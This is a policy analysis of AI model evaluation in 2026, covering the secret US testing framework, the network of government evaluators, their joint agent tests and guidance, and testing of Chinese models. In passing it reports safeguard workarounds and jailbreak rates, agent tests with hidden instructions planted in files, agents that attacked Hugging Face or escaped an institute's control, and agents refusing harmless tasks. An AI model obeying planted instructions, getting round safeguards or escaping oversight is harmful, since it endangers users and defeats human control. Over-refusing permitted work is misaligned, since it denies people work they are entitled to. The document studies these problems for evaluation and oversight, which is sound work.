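*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, suggests ways to increase the supply of outside evaluation. Governments could accredit evaluators, pay for public testing tools, fund independent groups and broker agreements between evaluators and companies. Government institutes could develop the tests that need classified information themselves. If the EU creates a task force, it should work on increasing the supply before it tightens the qualifications for evaluators, because stricter rules could otherwise leave more models with no outside evaluation.

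## The United States' unpublished testing framework

In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for the federal government's testing of AI models but has not published it. The government does this testing itself, and developers take part voluntarily. The European Union, by contrast, publishes its evaluation rules and leaves most of the testing to developers and the outside evaluators they find.

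### CAISI's agreements

CAISI, NIST's testing body, works through agreements with individual developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover evaluations before release and targeted research, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains.

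The tests will take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* reports, citing NIST, that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers may supply models with reduced safeguards. But CAISI can't order a developer to change or delay a model, so its findings matter only if the developer or another part of the government acts on them.

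### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. NIST has only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce.

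The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. The partners' early access is meant partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

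The order sets a maximum period of 30 days but no minimum. The full period would be just long enough for the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as suitable for most evaluations. But the government must also determine whether the model is covered, and the order doesn't specify whether it does this before the 30 days begin. The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold.

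Trump had been due to sign a stricter version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days' access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and provided for consulting the director of NIST directly instead of through the Secretary of Commerce. BGR's Sean Cooksey called the signed order substantially the same as the earlier drafts, but its shorter access period leaves evaluators less time to investigate surprising results and repeat tests.

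Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

### Two interventions before the framework was ready

Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic says it disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

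The dispute concerned a test of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around them, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the method exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, the British institute and private testers had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

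The administration accused Anthropic of recklessness. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

An independent evaluator could have tested these competing claims by giving the same hacking tasks to Fable 5 with the workaround, Mythos 5 without safeguards, and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said had the same capabilities the workaround revealed. The government's concern would be well founded if Fable 5 scored close to Mythos 5, but withdrawing it would have protected very little if it did no better than GPT-5.5. But Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It objected that if one narrow jailbreak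 justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Access returned the next day, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms.

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news". It also cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

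### What the framework reportedly contains

The administration met its 1 August deadline and went through the framework with selected companies at the White House three days later. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model is closed (its developer doesn't release the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September, Axios quoted a description of the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

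Officials from several parts of the government review the model while it is kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employee access. These limits could reduce the danger from unreleased models that companies use internally, which most pre-release testing does not address. They would apply only during the review, though, and officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, but it would not have affected the research model that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face unless OpenAI had submitted that model before the attack.

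The framework does not cover open models, so Reflection AI's Beam would not need a review. It also does not apply to Chinese developers. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). CAISI tests Chinese models separately.

In September, Axios reported that the framework, unlike the EU's AI Act, had no public standard for reporting incidents. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters particularly to Britain because American officials have asked companies to let US agencies test models first.

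### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics across the political spectrum say that developers now need the government's permission to release their best models, whatever the order calls the process. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June, that the order had in practice created involuntary preapproval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August. It argued that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's agreement two weeks later to limit GPT-5.6 was not really voluntary.

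Section 3(c) is the obvious reply. Just Security, a law and policy publication, adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. OpenAI could in principle have refused the government's request, but nobody has shown what would have happened if it had.

But section 3(c) gives developers limited protection. It says only that *this section* of the order doesn't authorise licensing. The government used a separate power, export controls, to stop Anthropic in June, and section 5 says that the order doesn't affect agencies' existing legal powers. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that was refused permission would have to challenge the refusal under some other law. The disclaimer is legally compatible with the June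 intervention, so it doesn't settle how voluntary the system is in practice.

Companies may also face indirect pressure to take part. The order has no penalty for staying out, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted partner status. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that voluntary rules could become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as groundwork for a mandatory system, and presents this partly as a strength, because such a system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

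"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June. But there were only two interventions, both in one month and before the framework was complete, so they are weaker evidence of how the government has treated developers since. In one respect the arrangement is worse for developers than an ordinary licence, which normally comes with published conditions and a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

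### What secrecy protects and what it prevents

The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but it doesn't require secrecy for the framework, which governs matters such as access and confidentiality. The White House chose to keep the framework secret, and Fortune (2026) reported that its reason was unclear.

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark's contents secret. Published test questions would probably end up in models' training data, making the scores less reliable. Realistic hacking tasks may also contain unpatched vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. Tests based on intelligence about foreign hackers could reveal what the NSA knows about them, or how it found out.

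Because the benchmark is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether it works. When the British institute's Cooling Tower range failed to measure skill with industrial equipment, readers could learn this because the institute explained where the model had got stuck. The NSA could make the same mistake, and only people with security clearances could notice. Many AI researchers have no clearance, and foreign researchers would struggle to get one.

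Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the government treats companies alike. Suppose the benchmark has 100 independent tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 50. A model with a true success rate of 45% would reach that threshold by luck about 18% of the time. If two rival companies each submitted a model with that true rate, the government would cover one and not the other about 30% of the time (2 × 0.18 × 0.82). The company with the covered model couldn't tell bad luck from favouritism without knowing the threshold, the scores and how the NSA handles borderline results.

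Favouritism is a serious concern because officials also help to choose who gets early access. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under secret rules the public might not find out if it did.

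Large developers also have the advantage of learning the rules first. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left smaller and open-source companies out of its preview. The immediate harm is limited because many of these companies' models are too weak for the framework to cover. But the companies can't prepare for rules they haven't read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes their fear that customers will come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

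Much of the process could be public without exposing the test questions:

| Part of the process | Reason to keep it secret | What outsiders could check if it were public |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them | Whether the tasks are realistic |
| Intelligence about attackers | It could expose the NSA's sources | Whether the tests match real threats |
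| Number of tasks and runs, budget, harness | Weak | How precise the scores are and how hard the testers tried |
| Threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Whether the NSA applies it consistently |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Weak | Whether politics or business interests affected the choice |

The threshold is the hardest part of the framework to justify publishing, because developers could aim below it. But the order already allows the government to share its assessments with developers, so the companies best able to do this may learn roughly where the threshold is anyway. The British institute's practice suggests a reasonable compromise. It keeps many tasks private but publishes how many attempts a model made, how large its budget was and what the test left out.

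Pressure on the White House has so far achieved little. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked it in September to publish the framework. A few days earlier, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued several agencies for information, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

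### Proposals for an outside check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the benchmark will stay classified and proposes two changes to the system around it. The first addresses the NSA director's double role of setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and because their outside work is limited, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

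A second team with clearances could repeat the NSA's tests and catch a faulty task or a borderline score. This would add some time to a review that may last only 30 days. But the centres would be much less independent of the government than of developers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already funds their work. The assessors might be good at finding technical errors but reluctant to report that a designation was political. An assessor that also reported to Congress would have more protection.

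The second proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, after consulting the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. A hospital network or electricity company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could cite the criteria when contesting the decision. This change would be easier to make, because the criteria needn't reveal anything about the tests.

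Representative Lori Trahan wants to go further and move oversight out of the security agencies. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put it under civilian leadership. Nolan quotes her argument that AI governance belongs where it "can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of real attackers, so the two would have to share the work. CAISI's tests in classified environments suggest they could.

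### What the states require

State laws are public, but the best-known ones don't require developers to undergo outside evaluation. California's SB-53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when releasing a model, to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law on this point. Illinois is stricter than either state because it requires annual audits.

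Congress may override some of these laws. According to the law firm Pillsbury's analysis of the June order, a bipartisan draft bill would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily displace certain state laws. If the final version displaced audit requirements like Illinois' without replacing them, developers would have fewer legal duties to admit outside auditors, and the public would depend more on federal tests whose rules it can't read.

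## The international network of government evaluators

The American government keeps its hacking benchmark secret, but it also belongs to a group of governments that jointly develop and publish testing methods. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The ten members founded the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its new purpose is to strengthen the science behind evaluations, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The United Kingdom coordinates the network in 2026.

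Members want different things from the network. The British institute writes mostly about trust and the adoption of AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The network works by consensus and publishes advice. It can't require a developer to hand over a model or a member to use a particular method. Any legal force comes from members' own laws, such as the EU law that lets the AI Office evaluate models itself. The advice might still gain some force indirectly, because the EU's code of practice requires state-of-the-art evaluations and the AI Office could treat the network's guidance as evidence of what counts as state of the art.

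In February 2026 members published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and report it in enough detail for others to repeat it. Few researchers would object to any of them. Members had not agreed on how much evaluators should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

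### Nine members test the same agents

The institutes found it harder to agree once they had to score the same transcripts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on the network's third joint exercise, which tested AI agents. The previous one, reported in June 2025, had tested models in conversation. Every member except the United States took part in the third exercise, though its hacking tests used software written by the US member, CAISI.

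Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The tests used two unnamed models as agents, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). Each attempted 156 tasks in English and in eight translations: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote some new ones.

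Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, such as sending the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the risk was accidental. For example, the agent might have to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password.

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, and between 14% and 35%. The best results in the earlier conversation tests had been around 99%. Overall, the models did slightly better in English, but this difference came entirely from Model A.

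These pass rates are a poor measure of danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by using its tools incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more capable model would make fewer of these mistakes and so look safer, but it might also be better at completing the malicious tasks. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the technical failures made it hard to tell how safely agents would behave as they improved.

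### What went wrong when they compared notes

The institutes also tested whether other AI models could do the scoring. One judge model's scores differed from the human scores on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, the human scorers marked it as a failure, while a judge model sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

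Errors of this size can change the conclusion. Suppose people would pass 46% of an agent's runs and the judge disagrees with them on 25% of the runs. If every disagreement is a run that people would fail and the judge passes, the judge's pass rate is 71%. If the disagreements cancel out, its pass rate is 46%, the same as the human rate, even though it is wrong about a quarter of the runs.

The human scorers also disagreed with each other over whether an agent may send somebody's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and some were more willing than others to mark a run as impossible to score.

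Translation caused another problem, since the institutes had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and the failure would be counted against the agent. Some of the simulated tools were also unrealistic. A simulated search of the code-sharing site GitHub didn't accept GitHub's usual search commands, which the agents kept using.

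Each model attempted each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance. Seah and colleagues sensibly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

UK AISI led the hacking tests, which used two open models and two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran them with ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than any of these settings.

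One of the models ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark. Doubling its token limit made almost no difference because the model was using its tokens unproductively. Both models stopped benefiting from additional tokens before they reached one million.

UK AISI later found that some newer models improved a great deal between 10 million and 100 million tokens. A token limit based on the joint exercise would therefore have been about right for the two models tested but far too low for these newer ones.

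Results also varied between repeated attempts at the same task. On the easier benchmark, one model had mixed results on 49% of the tasks and the other on 57%. Two institutes that each tried every task once could therefore produce quite different lists of what the same model can do.

### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* covers automatically scored tests and assumes that the evaluator is using existing benchmarks. It is the closest thing the network has to a shared technical standard, and it is largely American. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the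 US draft on automated benchmarks, and refers readers to that draft for detail at almost every step.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model could help somebody attack a water company first has to decide what the test is for. Estimating the risk of misuse requires getting the model's best performance, while comparing it with other models requires testing them all under similar conditions.

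The evaluator next defines the construct, the exact ability to be measured. "Knowledge of industrial control systems" is a better construct here than "hacking", which is too broad. The evaluator should score its parts separately so that weakness in one doesn't hide strength in another, which was a problem with the British institute's Cooling Tower range.

The evaluator then checks whether a benchmark is suitable by reading some of its questions and looking at how others have used it. If every leading model scores 95% on a benchmark, it can't distinguish between them. If the answers are online, the scores may reflect memorization.

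The protocol sets out how to run the test. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts can differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. The evaluator also has to decide how many questions and repeats the budget allows.

For elicitation, the network recommends dividing the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, uses 70% to 80% to tune the prompts and settings, and keeps 20% to 30% for the final score. This prevents the evaluator from tuning on the questions used for the final score, but it makes that score less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 50, a final score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with 7 points for all 200. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions matters more than the share. With a small benchmark,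 it would often be better to tune on fewer questions.

The evaluator should start with small trial runs, keep complete logs and record the exact version of everything. It should debug throughout, mostly by reading transcripts for cheating, refusals and signs that the model may have detected the test. The company hosting a model may also run a degraded version, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save money. The network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. This should reveal a faulty set-up unless the developer made the same mistake.

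### What the guidance leaves out

The water company would still have good reason to worry after the evaluator had followed every step:

| Outside the guidance | What the evaluator still wouldn't know |
|---|---|
| Tests of agents | Whether the model can carry out an attack as well as answer questions about one |
| Tests of safeguards | Whether an attacker could get past the model's filters |
| Uplift trials | Whether people do better with the model than with a web search |
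| Tests of tendencies | Whether the model might attack something without being asked |
| Building new tests | What to do if no public benchmark fits |
| Interpreting results | Whether the score is high enough to be dangerous |

Most of the security problems of 2026 fall into these gaps. Agents attacked Hugging Face, and the American government withdrew Claude Fable 5 in a dispute about its safeguards. The gap in the last row also affects tests that the guidance covers. Two institutes could follow the guidance perfectly, give a model the same score of 62%, and disagree about whether it needs stronger protection.

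A developer could truthfully advertise that its evaluator had followed international best practice even if the evaluator had only asked the model questions. The network can still reasonably defend the guidance's omissions. New evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, which are cheap and easy to repeat, and members have chosen agents as the next priority. The guidance also refers readers to other work on several of the missing subjects, and much of its advice already applies to agents.

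### Telling other people what a test found

Evaluation results are easier to interpret if the report contains the right information. The network's fullest advice on what to include is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote and the government department ISED published. It asks evaluators to state, at a minimum, what the test was for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is and whether they have a conflict of interest. OpenAI's list for outside evaluators included neither error bars nor conflicts of interest.

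The Canadian institute is open by default, with exceptions for dangerous material, ways to bypass safeguards, and questions that would leak into training data. The public gets enough to understand the result, developers get the details they need to fix a flaw, and trusted bodies such as the network's members can receive sensitive material under controls. This is better than publishing everything or classifying everything, because the people who see the details can check the summary that everyone else relies on.

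Staufer, Yang and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2025, called "audit cards". A card would record who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. The researchers found that most existing reports left out important context, including conflicts of interest and the auditors' level of access.

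Another group is trying to establish which practices experts agree on through a project called Evals-consensus. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes it as a Delphi study that consults people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. In a Delphi study, experts rate proposals individually, see how the others answered, and then rate them again. Evals-consensus appears to be the study for which *Evaluation Cards* (2026) systematically reviewed existing practices. The reviewers caution that their work involved a lot of subjective judgement and may under-represent newer or marginal views.

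Agreement among experts helps a government write a standard, but it doesn't show that a practice makes results more accurate. Joint exercises are better at showing whether it does. The third exercise, for example, showed that going from five attempts per task to ten did little to reduce the uncertainty in its hacking scores.

### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the network's two most prominent members disagreed over access to new models, which none of this guidance covers. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American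 official said the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute and made it available only to a group of American organisations. Kelly writes that the request reportedly also covered models the two companies had released on 22 September. If so, British testers who waited for the Americans would have got those models no earlier than the public did.

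On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph credited the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). UK AISI's 1 December results for GPT-6.2 Astra, from a version with its cyber safeguards off, are consistent with restored cooperation but don't show that the institute had the model before its release.

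Britain thus seems to have regained access through a minister's personal effort. One request had ended that access and another had restored it, so Britain could lose it again. Neither side could invoke a network rule on the order of testing, because none existed. The network's members had agreed on how to label log files but not yet on whether they could all see the models.

The American position has some justification. A model that finds unknown software flaws gives a head start to whoever has it first, and a government will want to fix its own systems before more people get access. UK AISI had also lost control of agents in July. But Britain has hospitals and banks to protect too, and the stated reason for the request was American security, with no mention of the British incident.

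### Should one institute rely on another's results?

If Britain could trust the American tests, going second would matter less, and it might not need to test some models at all. Skipping those tests would free up skilled evaluators, who are scarce, and leave fewer places from which a model could leak and fewer environments that have to contain it. It would also shorten delays. A 30-day American review followed by two weeks of British tests would hold up a release for more than six weeks, and a developer in a hurry could skip the British tests because they are voluntary.

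The United States and the EU set an encouraging precedent by relying on each other's inspections of drug factories, so the same plant doesn't need two visits. But American regulators first assessed the inspectorate of each EU country, and both sides could read the rules the other applied. Britain can't check the NSA's hacking benchmark in the same way while its contents and threshold are classified, unless the Americans share them privately.

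A second test also catches mistakes, mainly because the second team may use different tools and ideas. One team greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score by using better tools, and no number of repeats with the old tools would have revealed that ability. Extra attempts help too, but the first institute could run those itself. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of runs, going from 20 attempts to 40 cuts the chance of seeing no success from 36% to 13%, whichever institute runs them. Institutes that all adopt the same guidance and software will lose some of the benefit of having a second team, so members of the network shouldn't let their tests become too similar.

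Governments also have different interests. CAISI's stated aims include promoting American innovation, and a finding that delays an American model hurts the United States more than it hurts Kenya. An honest institute may still try less hard to find a result its government doesn't want.

Whether one institute should rely on another's results probably depends on the type of test. For automated question sets, one institute could accept another's score if it received the complete logs and re-ran a random sample. For tests of hacking agents and safeguards, where the result depends heavily on the testers' skill, two institutes should test separately and then compare transcripts. Britain and America have already tested models together, so they have the experience to do this.

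Most of the other members are in a weaker position, because developers have little reason to give early access to ten governments. These members can realistically either rely on British or American results or wait until a model is released. The Canadian proposal for sharing sensitive findings among trusted bodies would therefore help them more than another guide to running benchmarks, but only if Britain and the United States agreed to share their findings before a model's release.

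## Testing across rival states: Chinese models and military AI

China does not belong to the ten-member network, although Chinese companies make some of the strongest models that anyone can download. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI, neither would take the other's word that it was complying. Arms-control treaties deal with this problem through verification, which means collecting evidence that each side is keeping its promises. Governments already test rival countries' models, and the results give some idea of how much evidence testing could provide.

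### American tests of Chinese models

Anyone can test an open model without the developer's permission. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai couldn't choose the tests or edit the report. American developers rarely give outsiders that much freedom with their best models, so in this respect the leading Chinese models are easier to check.

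CAISI published its first large study of Chinese models in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

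The presentation was partisan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". One test counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and CAISI scored the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking on censorship that December. These results may interest buyers, but they don't show whether a model could help someone attack a power station. A Chinese official could easily have dismissed the whole report as marketing. The jailbreak figure also mattered less than it seemed, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals without a jailbreak.

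Later reports are more careful. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks it had committed to beforehand, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out a faulty set-up. It found that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, but cheaper to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The cost finding ran against the US government's interest in promoting American AI.

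To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, a 460-point gap that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

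| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
| Capture-the-flag hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

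By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. Contamination could explain part of the disagreement, since V4 did badly on two benchmarks whose tasks are not public. But the largest gap is on the hacking benchmark, which is public, so V4 may also be worse at long practical tasks.

The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's choices. CAISI gave mathematics, where V4 is nearly level, the same weight as hacking, where V4 is far behind. It also limited the hacking runs to a million tokens, weighted by type. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from large token budgets, so the measured gap might have been different with a higher limit.

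Chinese models have since narrowed the gap in hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June, hacked about as well as an American model from February. In July the British and American institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the model that took over The Last Ones once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also covers ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20.

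METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. In mid-2025 it found DeepSeek's newest models about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024. That lag is close to CAISI's later estimate, and METR has no duty to promote American technology.

### China's own tests

China regulates the release of chatbots more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service can influence public opinion. A national standard in force since November 2025 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 of them. Companies can do the assessment themselves or hire a third party.

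The standard mainly concerns what a chatbot says, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. But Chinese researchers do test for such abilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of hacking, biology, deception and self-replication, and reported that no model had crossed its "red lines".

China's nearest equivalent to UK AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. A foreign government that wanted a joint test would therefore have to find out which member could do the work and which ministry could approve it.

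### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say little. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September.

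Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence". But the Chinese version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI.

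Berkowitz also raises the more practical problem that nobody has said which incidents qualify. Another difficulty is that a government can't warn a rival about an incident its companies haven't noticed or reported. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed days to find evidence that its own agents were responsible.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to promising cooperation on testing when he said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is much easier than sharing models or results, and neither government has announced an agreement to test the other's models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that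 when the leaders met in Shenzhen the following week, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

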